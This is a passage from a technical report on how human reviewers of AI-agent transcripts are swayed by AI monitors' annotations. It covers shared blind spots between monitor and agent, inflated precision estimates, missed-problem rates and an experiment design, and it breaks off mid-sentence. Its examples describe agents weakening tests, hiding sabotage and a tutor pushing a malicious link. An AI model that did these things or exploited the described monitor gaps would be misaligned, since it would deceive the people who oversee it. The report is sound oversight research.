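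The length of transcripts should make omission errors more common, because reviewers will use the monitor's marks to choose what to read. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing AI judges, reviewed only transcripts in which a judge had flagged an error, because reading the others would have meant repeating the judges' work.

Length also makes annotations more useful. On Xu and colleagues' questions about long stories, suggestions raised accuracy from 35% to 54%. The researchers think the suggestions gave people a specific idea to check against the text. But on tedious questions, people sometimes accepted a wrong suggestion to avoid the work. Some people who had already formed a strong opinion from their own reading rejected a correct suggestion. These explanations come from the researchers' reading of individual questions, so they are tentative at best.

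One advantage of text over images is that reviewers can search it. A reviewer who searched for every edit to a test file would find step 61 in seconds, whether or not the monitor had marked it. But they would first have to think to look for edited tests, and a label about concealment gives them no reason to.

### Little training and less feedback

Radiologists train for years, and they learn how some of their cases turned out from biopsies and later diagnoses. In most of the clinical experiments, experienced readers resisted wrong output better than novices did. Transcript review has no comparable training. The people who label transcripts for research include penetration testers, graduate students and online workers, and a company's reviewers may know a lot about software but little about how agents misbehave.

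Without training, people can be very poor at spotting a deceptive AI. In the game *RogueAI* (2026), players question AI agents and try to identify the deceptive one. They succeeded in 235 of 415 sessions, or 56.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Players who asked the maximum number of questions did no better than average.

For a choice between two agents, that result corresponds to a d′ of about 0.24. The ideal shift in response to a label, ln(r) ÷ d′, is larger for less skilled people. In the earlier example of the label "serious", a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 should lower the cut-off by about 0.5. A reviewer with a d′ of 0.24 should lower it by about 3, and so confirm nearly everything with that label. That reviewer would be right to defer to the monitor, but would be useless as a check on it. Company reviewers are presumably more skilled than the game's players, though nobody has published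 how much more.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising automated systems weakens the skills that supervision requires, because people get less practice at doing the work. This is a position paper that draws mostly on other kinds of automation, so it doesn't establish that transcript reviewers' skills decline, but it does give a reason to measure them over time. They also point out that experts over-rely on AI just outside their speciality, as when an experienced developer has an agent write code in an unfamiliar language. A security specialist may likewise be close to a novice when reviewing a transcript about training a model.

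Missing feedback should strengthen the bias, because reviewers who never learn which flags were wrong can't work out how far to trust the monitor. Until recently, even developers had little evidence of how accurate their monitors were. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) explains that METR had been using monitors without a labelled dataset to test them on, so it built one. But feedback also has a drawback, since Caruso and colleagues found a stronger prevalence effect in people who received it.

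### Blind spots the monitor shares with the agent

A monitor may be closely related to the agent whose transcript it reads, a problem that doesn't arise when software reads mammograms. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor its internal coding agents, which presumably also ran on OpenAI's models. If a model's training leads it to treat a weakened test as a reasonable fix, another model from the same family may not flag it.

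Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. There is a little evidence that using a monitor from another developer helps. When *iOSWorld* (2026) compared AI judges on 32 transcripts from a GPT model, a Gemini judge agreed with humans slightly better than a GPT judge did.

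Switching to another developer's model won't remove the overlap, though. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three developers' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier work. If the errors are equally large, averaging three forecasts reduces the error variance by only about 15% at a correlation of 0.77, compared with 53% at 0.2. The comparison with humans probably exaggerates the models' shared blind spots, because an unpredictable event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, and the human figures come from other questions. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern in grading, where language models repeated nearly all of a specialised judge's confident errors.

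None of these studies tested whether a model overlooks misconduct by models in its own family. A model that would itself weaken a test might still detect that behaviour in another model's transcript.

Shared blind spots make it riskier for a reviewer to trust the monitor, though they don't increase that trust. When the monitor can't recognise a kind of misconduct, a missing mark is no evidence that the misconduct didn't occur. A second monitor may not expose the gap either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that its method detects shared errors through contradictions in the models' answers, so it misses errors that are internally consistent.

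People may be well placed to catch the model's mistakes on transcripts. On mammograms, unaided readers struggled with many of the same cancers as the software. On Xu and colleagues' sabotage transcripts, the human raters' majority verdict was right 42% of the time and GPT-5-mini was right 58% of the time, and the two disagreed on about 60% of the transcripts. It follows that the majority verdict was right on roughly half of the transcripts that the model got wrong, but on only about a third of those it got right. The raters spotted familiar kinds of fraud, while the model caught sabotage hidden in routine operations, such as wrong payment amounts.

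Some of this difference may come from how readily the people and the model answered "suspicious", not from their ability to detect sabotage. Two-thirds of the sabotage transcripts were deceptive, so answering "suspicious" every time would have beaten both. If the people mostly said no and the model mostly said yes, they would have been right on different transcripts without either being good at the task. But if their abilities do differ, reviewers who stop looking where the monitor has marked nothing will miss problems they could have found, which makes omission errors more damaging than they are on scans.

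### Misbehaviour that no monitor was built to find

Breast cancer looks much the same from one year to the next, but a new agent may misbehave in ways that earlier agents could not. Monitors can miss violations that their instructions don't cover. In Caldwell and colleagues' study, judges that saw a general policy and the agent's proposed action, but not the user's request, missed almost all the violations, because the relevant limits were in the request.

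A monitor can also give reviewers the wrong questions. In another of Xu and colleagues' conditions, GPT-5-mini divided each problem into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and passed the rest to people. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. The model produced ten questions about gardening and none about the tutor's behaviour. The procedure gave the wrong final answer on all 17 transcripts in the comparison. The model's design was more at fault than human judgement, but reviewers who rely on a monitor's summary could be misled in the same way.

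Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that judges who read one transcript at a time miss violations that are visible only when several are read together. A reviewer who studies only the flagged transcript will miss them too, however careful they are.

The bias should do more harm on new kinds of problems if reviewers trust a monitor there as much as they learned to on familiar ones. The closest evidence comes from a clinical study by Alberdi and colleagues, in which some readers did not notice when the software began missing more cancers. Unlike a scan, a transcript may also be written with its readers in mind.

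### Which clinical findings are likely to carry over

| Clinical finding | Does it apply to transcripts? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A displayed label moves verdicts towards it, whether right or wrong | Likely | Suggested labels had the same effect on people annotating text, and labels about misconduct are harder to refute |
| Readers miss more of the problems that the aid left unmarked | Likely | Reviewers can't read everything in a long transcript, so marks have more influence on what they read |
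| An aid can help overall while making people worse at finding some kinds of problem | Likely | This follows from averaging over problems that the aid catches at different rates |
| Experienced readers resist wrong output better than novices | Uncertain | Experience did not always help radiologists, and it is unclear who counts as experienced in transcript review |
| Readers can often dismiss false marks | Uncertain | It should hold for claims that a reviewer can check at one step, but less so for judgements about intent |
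| People miss more targets when they are rare | Uncertain | Reviewers look for many kinds of problem and get little feedback, both of which may change the effect |
| People and the aid find the same cases difficult | Unlikely | People and GPT-5-mini tended to be right on different sabotage transcripts, though the evidence is thin |
| Sensitivity falls by a particular amount, such as the 32 points in Nottingham | Unlikely | The figure depends on the choice of cases, the software and the readers |
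| AI support finds more problems with 44% fewer readings, as in Sweden | Unlikely | That result came from one AI system and one screening procedure, for a disease that doctors can confirm |

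## How biased reviews distort the monitor's measured accuracy

Companies often measure a monitor's accuracy by counting how many of its flags reviewers confirm. If the monitor's label sways reviewers toward agreeing with it, that count makes the monitor look more accurate than it is.

Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 transcripts and flags 1,000, of which 600 contain a real problem, so its true precision is 60%. Blind reviewers, who can't see the monitor's annotations, accept 90% of the real flags and 10% of the false ones. Reviewers who see the annotations accept 97% of the real flags and 40% of the false ones.

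| Reviewers | Real flags confirmed (of 600) | False flags confirmed (of 400) | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 540 | 40 | 58% |
| Swayed by the label | 582 | 160 | 74% |

The swayed reviewers dismiss fewer real problems, but the company now believes that about three-quarters of its monitor's flags are correct. It could also choose the wrong monitor. Suppose a rival monitor has a true precision of 65% but shows reviewers only the transcript. If those reviewers judge 90% of flags correctly, they will confirm 62% of the rival's flags, and the company will keep its less precise monitor because reviewers confirmed 74% of its flags.

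Blind review removes the label's influence but not the reviewers' own mistakes. The measured accuracy of 58% is close to the true figure only because the 60 real problems reviewers reject and the 40 false alarms they accept nearly cancel out. In the earlier sandbagging queue, where 3% of flags were correct, the same reviewers would confirm about 12% of flags.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen showed how to estimate the prevalence of a disease from a test that makes mistakes. In transcript review, the reviewer takes the place of the test. Let a be the share of flags that reviewers confirm and p the monitor's true precision. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the formula by adding up the two ways in which a positive result can arise:

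a = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (a + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity and specificity here are the reviewers', measured on flagged transcripts. With the right values, both groups' verdicts lead back to 60%:

blind: (0.58 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.48 ÷ 0.80 = 0.60

swayed: (0.742 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.97 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.342 ÷ 0.57 = 0.60

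The company can estimate those values by mixing seeded transcripts whose correct answers it already knows in with the real ones. Reviewers who normally see annotations must also see them on the seeded transcripts, and some of those annotations must be wrong. If the company tested its reviewers without annotations and used the resulting 90% rates to correct verdicts that annotations had swayed, it would get (0.742 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ 0.80, or 80%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure.

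A blind subsample is safer because there is less to correct. If the company picks, say, 200 of the 1,000 flags at random and hides the annotations, reviewers will probably confirm about 116 of them, or 58%, which the correction raises to 60%. The subsample also gives an estimate almost as exact as the full set does. According to the variance formula that Edwards and colleagues give, with 100 seeded problems and 100 seeded harmless cases, blind verdicts on 200 flags determine the precision to within about 10 percentage points either way, compared with about 9 points for swayed verdicts on all 1,000.

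The seeded set can have a different mix of real and harmless cases than the queue. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested the correction on AI judges with mismatched mixes and found almost no bias. But the seeded cases must be about as hard to judge as those in the queue, because obvious fakes would make reviewers look more accurate than they are.

The correction becomes unstable when reviewers approve nearly everything. If they accept 97% of real flags and 90% of false ones, the correction's denominator is only 0.07. Estimating their specificity at 8% or 12% instead of the true 10% then gives a corrected precision of 44% or 69%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability. Having few known answers causes similar problems. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three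 of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

AI researchers mostly use the formula the other way round. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), for example, uses human labels as the truth to correct a model's verdicts. If the people who supplied those labels saw the model's verdicts while labeling, the correction treats their bias as truth.

### Misses that nobody checks for

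Precision depends only on the flagged transcripts. To calculate the monitor's recall, also called sensitivity, the company needs to know how many problems the monitor missed. If 0.2% of the 99,000 unflagged transcripts contain a problem, the monitor missed 198 and its recall is 600 ÷ 798, or 75%. But if reviewers read only flagged transcripts, they find only the problems that the monitor flagged, so any monitor, however poor, would appear to have 100% recall.

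Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 imaginary patients who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But if the biopsied patients are representative of their groups, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans have cancer, as do about 50 of the 400 with normal scans. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of about 57%.

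The bias was common in medicine, and researchers often overlooked it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals and another that found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

The calculation that turned 91% into 57% uses a method by Begg and Greenes. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that the method uses the proportion of disease among verified patients to estimate the number of cases among the unverified. In its simplest form, it assumes that only the first test's result affected who got verified. A company can satisfy this assumption by reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts, but not by reading only those that users complained about, because those are more likely than other unflagged transcripts to contain problems.

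Reviewers also need to read flagged and unflagged transcripts with equal care. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. Studying flagged transcripts for twenty minutes and skimming unflagged ones would have the same effect. Mixing both kinds in one queue and hiding the annotations keeps reviewers from knowing which kind they are reading.

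### How many unflagged transcripts to read

Because misses are rare, a small sample will often contain none, and a single case can change the estimated sensitivity substantially. In Cronin and Vickers's example, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77% if biopsies had found two cancers among the 40 patients with normal scans, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none.

For the monitor in the example, the table shows what samples of different sizes would reveal if reviewers made no mistakes. The last column gives the 95% range for the monitor's recall when the expected number of problems turns up:

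| Unflagged transcripts read | Problems expected | Chance of finding none | Range for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 37% | 35% to 99% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 2% | 54% to 92% |
| 5,000 | 10 | Almost zero | 62% to 86% |
| 10,000 | 20 | Almost zero | 66% to 83% |

A company needs to read about 1,500 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, and at least 5,000 for a useful estimate. At ten minutes each, 5,000 transcripts would take more than 800 hours. If the company reads n transcripts and finds no misses, the miss rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ n. After 500 transcripts with no misses, the miss rate could therefore be as high as about 0.6%, and the monitor's recall as low as 50%.

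Reviewers' mistakes make it harder to estimate how many transcripts contain real problems. In a sample of 10,000 transcripts with 20 real problems, blind reviewers who are right 90% of the time would confirm 18 of the real problems and wrongly confirm 998 of the 9,980 harmless transcripts. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which adjusts for reviewers' error rates, still gives the true rate of 0.2% if the company knows exactly what share of harmless transcripts the reviewers clear (their specificity). If the company estimates that share at 91% instead of 90%, the corrected rate is 1.4%, and if it estimates 89%, the corrected rate is negative. More careful readers therefore have to re-examine all 1,016 transcripts that the first reviewers confirmed.

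If the monitor gives every transcript a score, the company can save some work by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. For example, if the highest-scoring tenth of the unflagged transcripts contains 150 of the 198 misses, reading 1,000 from that tenth and 1,000 from the rest, then weighting the results by group size, is as informative as reading about 3,400 at random. The company still has to sample low-scoring transcripts, because a monitor that doesn't detect weakened tests may give the transcript with step 61 a very low score.

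Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but a full human reading confirmed 23 defects. No correction can recover the true defect rate from a gate that never flags anything. However, this result is little evidence of how well the AI judge reads, because the gate ignored the judge's quality scores and reacted only to crashes and fixed rules. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125.

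### Why agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Companies often check reviewers by having two people judge the same transcript. In the example, two blind reviewers whose mistakes are independent would agree on 82% of the flags. Two swayed reviewers whose mistakes are also independent would agree less often, on 77%, because each would be about equally likely to confirm or reject a false flag.

Reviewers agree more often when the annotations mislead them about the same transcripts. Suppose that 150 of the 400 false flags come with explanations so plausible that each reviewer accepts 95% of those flags, but only 7% of the other 250. Each reviewer still accepts 40% of the false flags overall, but two reviewers now agree on 92% of all flags. Each judges 82% of flags correctly, compared with 90% for the blind reviewers. A manager who judged the groups by how often their reviewers agree would therefore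 prefer the less accurate one.

Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when it was measured against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. They warn that higher agreement is a good sign only if the model's suggestions are more correct than people's own judgements, which is hard to prove for subjective labels.

*MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, had human annotators check an AI judge's verdicts while they could see the judge's written evidence. They agreed with the judge 82.6% of the time and with each other 79.3% of the time, so the paper concludes that the judge was statistically indistinguishable from another annotator. That may be true, but seeing the evidence could have produced the same pattern by making annotators more likely to agree with the judge, and so with each other.

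### Training the next monitor on the verdicts

A company may also use its reviewers' verdicts to train the next monitor. In the example, the swayed reviewers would supply 742 transcripts labelled as problems, 160 of which are harmless. If many of those harmless transcripts show agents encoding commands to keep the quotation marks intact, the new monitor will learn to treat this encoding as concealment.

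The new monitor could still be an improvement. If it perfectly reproduced the swayed reviewers' verdicts on these 1,000 transcripts, it would flag 742, of which 582 would be real problems, raising true precision from 60% to 78%. A monitor that reproduced the blind verdicts would reach 93%, though it would flag only 540 of the real problems. But a company relying on the swayed reviewers' verdicts would measure the new monitor's precision as 100%. More training on verdicts from the same reviewers would not remove the 160 errors, because the reviewers would confirm them again each round.

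If the company also uses unflagged transcripts as examples of harmless behaviour, the 198 missed problems would train the new monitor to miss the same kinds of problem. They would be only 0.2% of those examples, but perhaps most of the training data's examples of one kind of misconduct. In its MALT dataset, METR (2025) kept 8,229 runs that it presumed harmless separate from the runs that people had reviewed. It expected about 6% of the presumed-harmless runs, or nearly 500, to be mislabelled, and scored its monitors only on the reviewed runs.

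The strength of this loop in practice remains uncertain. Schroeder and colleagues raise the concern about training data but did not train a model on their annotators' labels.

### How developers have checked published judges

Three published validations differ in which transcripts people read and what they knew about the model's verdict. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of AI agents, reports that researchers used Docent to search 1,634 transcripts for shortcuts, broken instructions and other behaviours, then examined a sample of those it flagged. Checking only flagged transcripts can measure precision but not recall. Hiding Docent's explanations would not have made the check fully blind, since anyone who knew how the sample was chosen would know that Docent had flagged every transcript in it.

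Anthropic's Bloom, which generates test conversations and scores them for a chosen behaviour, had a more independent check. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) chose 40 transcripts with scores ranging from low to high and labelled them by hand, independently of the judge models. The scores from one judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human labels, where 1 means an identical order.

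That figure probably overstates how well the judge performs. Its developers had refined its instructions using mistakes made by Opus 4.1 and another Claude model, and they labelled the test transcripts themselves. A sample spread across the whole range of scores is also easier to rank than ordinary traffic, where most transcripts would score low. With 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours, there are only three or four for each behaviour.

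In the third check, from *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), one author relabelled a tenth of the items in each validation task without seeing the AI judge's answers. For one category of a word-based detector, precision was 16.4% by the author's labels and 11.5% by the judge's, but the sample was too small to show which was closer. To look for misses, the author also read 29 of 300 turns that the detector had passed. Even if all 29 were harmless, up to 10% of such turns could still be harmful.

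Hiding the AI judge's verdict from reviewers can take little effort. In *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal witnesses, annotators received a blank form and the same definitions as the judge, but not its scores, so disagreements could show where people and the model applied the definitions differently. The recommender study, by contrast, reports that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, "which anchors toward it".

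## How to design an experiment on transcript reviewers

To correct a monitor's measured precision, a company needs the error rates of the people who reviewed its flags, and those rates change when the reviewers see annotations. The company can measure them with and without annotations in an experiment that takes each reviewer about two working days. Much of the design can come from medicine, where the FDA's guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) advises makers of computer-assisted detection (CAD) software on how to compare readers with and without the software.

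In the protocol below, each reviewer judges 72 transcripts in three blocks of 24, with a different condition in each block. A third of the transcripts contain a real problem, and a third of the annotations are wrong. At ten minutes a transcript, the reading takes twelve hours, and practice adds about two more.

### Three arms

In the first arm, reviewers see the bare transcript, without any sign of whether the monitor flagged it. In the second, they see the annotations from the start, as in most review tools. In the third, they record a verdict on the bare transcript, then see the annotations and may revise the verdict.

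The first arm provides the unaided verdicts needed to calculate the bias. The FDA recommends the same kind of control and says both arms should use the same reading method. For transcripts, that means the same screen, search function, form and time limit, so that only the annotations differ. Comparing the second and third arms shows whether the timing of the annotations matters. *Who Goes First?* (2022) made this comparison with 19 radiologists, some of whom saw the AI's output together with the X-ray and some only after making a provisional diagnosis.

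Running only the third arm and comparing each reviewer's first verdict with the revised one would cost less. But reviewers who expect help may read carelessly at first, as in the earlier CAD studies of this kind, and the FDA warns that this can exaggerate the aid's benefit. Reviewers also get extra time with each case, and might have changed some verdicts on a second look even without the aid.

The unaided arm lets experimenters check whether reviewers are careless in their first readings because they know AI output will follow. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 secondary-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without AI. The students' verdicts matched the dataset's labels 60.4% of the time when they worked without AI, and also 60.4% of the time when they gave a verdict just before seeing its output,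 so knowing that the output would follow did not make them careless.

The FDA suggests withholding the aid on a random share of cases, which readers discover only after their first verdict, to discourage careless first readings. The protocol does this for 4 of the 24 transcripts in the third arm, drawn separately for each reviewer. The reviewer rereads those four without the aid, and the verdicts that change show how much a second look achieves on its own.

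### The transcripts and their answers

Half of the transcripts are planted, so the experimenters know the right answers for them. Because planted transcripts may look artificial, the other half are real, and experts have to determine what the agent did in those.

The experimenters should plant a problem by prompting an agent to misbehave and keeping the whole run. If they pasted a weakened test into a harmless transcript instead, later steps would still refer to the original test, and a careful reviewer would notice. They also need harmless runs with suspicious-looking steps, like the base64 command in the payment example, because otherwise reviewers could dismiss false labels too easily.

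Three experts judge the real transcripts without seeing the monitor's annotations, each other's ratings or the reviewers' verdicts. None of them should also be a reviewer, and the FDA advises the same separation for scans. If all three experts agree, their judgment is taken as the correct answer. Otherwise, the transcript counts as undecided. The experimenters should fix this rule in advance. In the knee experiment, the experts resolved disagreements by discussion, and Baltay and colleagues report that images with identical initial ratings sometimes ended up with different grades.

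Undecided cases can change an experiment's result. AI assistance raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their verdicts were scored against labels from the public dataset that had also supplied the AI's training labels. A panel of one radiologist and two residents then judged the 50 X-rays blind and found 23 indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy by the panel's answers rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, and the main analysis could not rule out chance. On the 23 indeterminate images, the AI had moved 116 verdicts towards the dataset's label and 26 away from it. These changes accounted for most of the benefit measured against the dataset's labels, but the panel could not say which verdicts were right.

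The panel's kappa on whether a knee was diseased was only 0.38, so Baltay and colleagues don't claim that its answers are closer to the truth. A company would have a worse problem if it used the monitor's own labels as the correct answers for hard transcripts, since every reviewer who followed the monitor would then score as correct.

Undecided transcripts are still useful, because bias can be measured without knowing the correct verdict. A company with time to spare could add a few to each block and measure only how much the label changes reviewers' verdicts. Labels may well have the most influence on these transcripts.

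### Rotating the annotations

If a wrong annotation always accompanies the same transcript, nobody can tell whether reviewers failed because of the annotation or because the transcript was hard. The experimenters therefore prepare several versions of the annotations for each transcript. The payment example has a real problem at step 61 and an innocent step that looks suspicious at step 140, so it could have these three:

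- **Correct:** the monitor marks step 61 and labels it a weakened test.
- **False label:** the monitor does the same, but also marks step 140 and labels it concealment.
- **Missing mark:** the monitor marks nothing.

Each wrong version differs from the correct one in only one way, so the experimenters know what caused a change in reviewers' judgments. In the original example, the monitor made both mistakes at once. If reviewers then overlooked step 61, the mark at step 140 might have distracted them, or the lack of a mark at step 61 might have reassured them. A company that cares most about this combination could add it as a fourth version.

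The experimenters divide the reviewers into four groups and rotate the versions among them. These are the versions that each group sees for four transcripts with real problems:

| Transcript | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment software | Correct | Correct | False label | Missing mark |
| Second transcript | Missing mark | Correct | Correct | False label |
| Third transcript | False label | Missing mark | Correct | Correct |
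| Fourth transcript | Correct | False label | Missing mark | Correct |

Every transcript appears in every version, and every group gets the same mix of versions. When the experimenters average each version's results over the four transcripts, differences in difficulty between the transcripts therefore cancel out. This arrangement is a form of Latin square, a grid in which each entry occurs equally often in every row and column. The FDA suggests the same principle for randomising reader studies.

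A harmless transcript can't have a missing mark because it contains no problem, so one group sees it with a false label and the other three see it correctly unmarked. Each block has 8 transcripts with real problems and 16 harmless ones. In a block with annotations, a reviewer sees 6 false labels and 2 missing marks, so the annotations are wrong for 8 of the 24 transcripts.

The wrong annotations have to be believable. Experimenters can run several monitors over the transcripts, keep the monitors' wrong annotations, and write any others they need in the same style. All versions should have the same parts: a label, marks and a short explanation. Confidence scores are best left to a separate experiment, because reviewers can misread them. In the knee experiment, a score of 0% meant that the AI was undecided, but Baltay and colleagues suspect some students thought it meant the AI was almost certainly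 wrong.

With rotation, researchers also don't need to pick transcripts on which the monitor failed. The FDA advises against choosing cases by the software's performance, though researchers studying its failures have often done so. Rotation is somewhat unrealistic because it spreads wrong annotations evenly across transcripts, while a real monitor's mistakes probably cluster on transcripts that are hard for it. The experiment therefore measures the harm a wrong annotation does on a typical transcript in the set.

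### Why reviewers read each transcript only once

In a fully crossed design, every reviewer judges every transcript under every condition. The FDA notes that this gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases, because each reviewer and each case is compared with itself across conditions. In a parallel design, each reviewer works under only one condition. Jain and colleagues used this design in their fact-checking experiments, recruiting separate raters for each of ten formats. Nobody sees the same case twice, and practice with one format can't affect the results of another. But the experiment needs more reviewers, because it compares different people.

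*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) analyses a dataset on radiologists that covers three experimental designs. In one, 159 radiologists read separate cases with and without AI. In another, 33 read the same cases both ways in separate sessions. In the third, 35 read 50 cases unaided and then reviewed them again with AI, so any change in their readings could come from the AI, the second look or both.

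A crossed design requires a gap between readings that is long enough for people to forget the cases. The FDA recommends at least four weeks, and Kim and colleagues left an average of 45 days. Three arms would require two gaps, so the experiment would last at least eight weeks. People also drop out between readings. Baltay and colleagues lost 17 of their 68 students over one 28-day gap.

A four-week gap may also be too short for transcripts. Normal mammograms look much alike, but a transcript records a distinct series of events, and a reviewer could easily remember the agent that weakened a payment test. Nobody seems to have measured how long reviewers remember transcripts. A company that wants a crossed design could find out with little effort by showing reviewers a mix of new transcripts and ones they read a month earlier, and asking which they recognise.

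The protocol avoids the problem by having each reviewer work in all three arms but read each transcript only once. All reviewers read the three sets of 24 transcripts in the same sequence, preferably on different days. The experimenters divide reviewers evenly among the six possible orders of the arms, so each set appears equally often in each arm. Six orders and four annotation groups make 24 combinations, so the number of reviewers should be a multiple of 24. The exact number depends on the size of the effect the company wants to detect.

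The order matters because each block can affect the next. Reviewers who have just spent four hours with the monitor's annotations may keep looking for the things it tends to mark. Starting every reader unaided, as in the Nottingham mammography study, prevents this but mixes the AI's effect with other changes between the rounds. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, also started readers unaided for this reason, and put a condition with boxes around suspicious regions last. Readers missed fewer cancers with the boxes, but they were also seeing the X-rays for the fourth time.

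With all six orders, the experimenters can check for such effects. In the first block, a third of the reviewers are in each arm, all of them read the same 24 transcripts, and none has worked with the annotations in an earlier block. The first block is therefore a small parallel experiment within the larger one. Its result is less precise than that of the full comparison, but more trustworthy if the two clearly differ.

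### How many wrong annotations reviewers will tolerate

The experiment needs enough wrong annotations to measure their effect, but if there are too many, reviewers may stop taking the monitor seriously, which would make the bias look smaller than it is in practice. The share of wrong AI results has varied widely between experiments. Bernstein and colleagues made 12 of 90 results wrong, or 13%. The share was 30% in the knee experiment and a third in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024). Four of the last seven suggestions that Beck and colleagues showed were wrong.

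Even the lowest of these shares was enough to show a large effect. On the four cancers that the AI wrongly called normal, Bernstein's radiologists missed 3% without AI and between 21% and 33% with it, depending on how the researchers presented the AI's results. Each condition had only 20 readings, from five radiologists on four cases, and a company would want far more readings than that.

It is unknown what share of annotations can be wrong before reviewers start to discount them, but the limit seems to be high when people get no feedback. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, three wrong suggestions at the start didn't change how people treated the later ones, and Kunar's volunteers kept responding to boxes that were wrong nine times out of ten. Reviewers will therefore probably tolerate one wrong annotation in three, though those with professional experience of monitors may be less patient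 than volunteers. After each block, the experimenters should ask reviewers what share of the annotations they thought were correct. They should also check whether wrong annotations had less influence late in a block than early on. If so, the experiment has probably underestimated the bias in a queue where the monitor is usually right.

### What to tell the reviewers

Reviewers need accurate information about how reliable the monitor is. If the experimenters told them it was nearly always right, following it would be a sensible response to false information, not automation bias. The instructions should list the kinds of misconduct the monitor was set to detect. They should also state that about a third of the annotations contain a mistake, and that these mistakes include both false labels and missed problems.

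Practice should match the instructions. Kim and colleagues started with only correct marks, which suits a demonstration that bias exists but inflates an estimate of its size. In this design, reviewers practise on ten transcripts without annotations and then on three with annotations, one of which is wrong. None of the thirteen appears again in the experiment. *Who Goes First?* also included a ten-question test on the instructions before the task, which would catch reviewers who misunderstand what a mark means.

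The experimenters should not tell reviewers how many transcripts contain a problem, because reviewers would adjust their cut-off to the number. Telling them that problems are more common than in the live queue is enough. Bernstein and colleagues withheld the figure for this reason, and also invented a cover story in which the radiologists were evaluating several commercial AI programs. One of the six radiologists realized the story was false, and the researchers excluded that person from the analysis.

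A cover story is a poor idea inside a company, even though it keeps reviewers from being on their guard, because the same reviewers have to trust their instructions the following week. Experimenters can tell them that the experiment compares ways of displaying annotations and that some annotations contain deliberate mistakes, without saying which. This may make reviewers more vigilant than usual, which would make the measured bias too small. Afterwards, experimenters should show them the right answers so that nobody returns to work misled by a planted mistake.

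### Whom to recruit

The participants should be people who review transcripts for a living or soon will. The FDA warns that a few readers with similar training, for example from one clinic, may not represent everyone who will use a device. So a company should recruit from several teams and include both new and experienced reviewers, but leave out anyone who wrote the monitor's instructions. If it has too few reviewers, it can add software engineers or penetration testers from outside and analyse them as a separate group. Online workers are easier to find, but their results would be weak evidence of how specialists perform.

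Random assignment should balance reviewers' experience across the groups, as it did in *Who Goes First?*. Asking reviewers about their attitudes to AI a week or so beforehand would also help, since the sceptics in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught more of the wrong suggestions.

Managers will want to know whether weaker reviewers gain most from annotations, but they can easily get a false answer. A reviewer who does badly on the unaided transcripts partly through bad luck will tend to do better in the next block even without annotations, so any annotations shown there will seem to have helped. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, an analysis of 140 radiologists, found a link between poor unaided performance and benefit from AI when it used the same cases to calculate both. With separate cases, the link across all diseases combined was no longer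 significant. Here, the ten practice transcripts without annotations serve as the separate cases, though ten give only a rough measure of a reviewer's skill.

### What to record

The review form should collect the following for each transcript, and both verdicts in the third arm:

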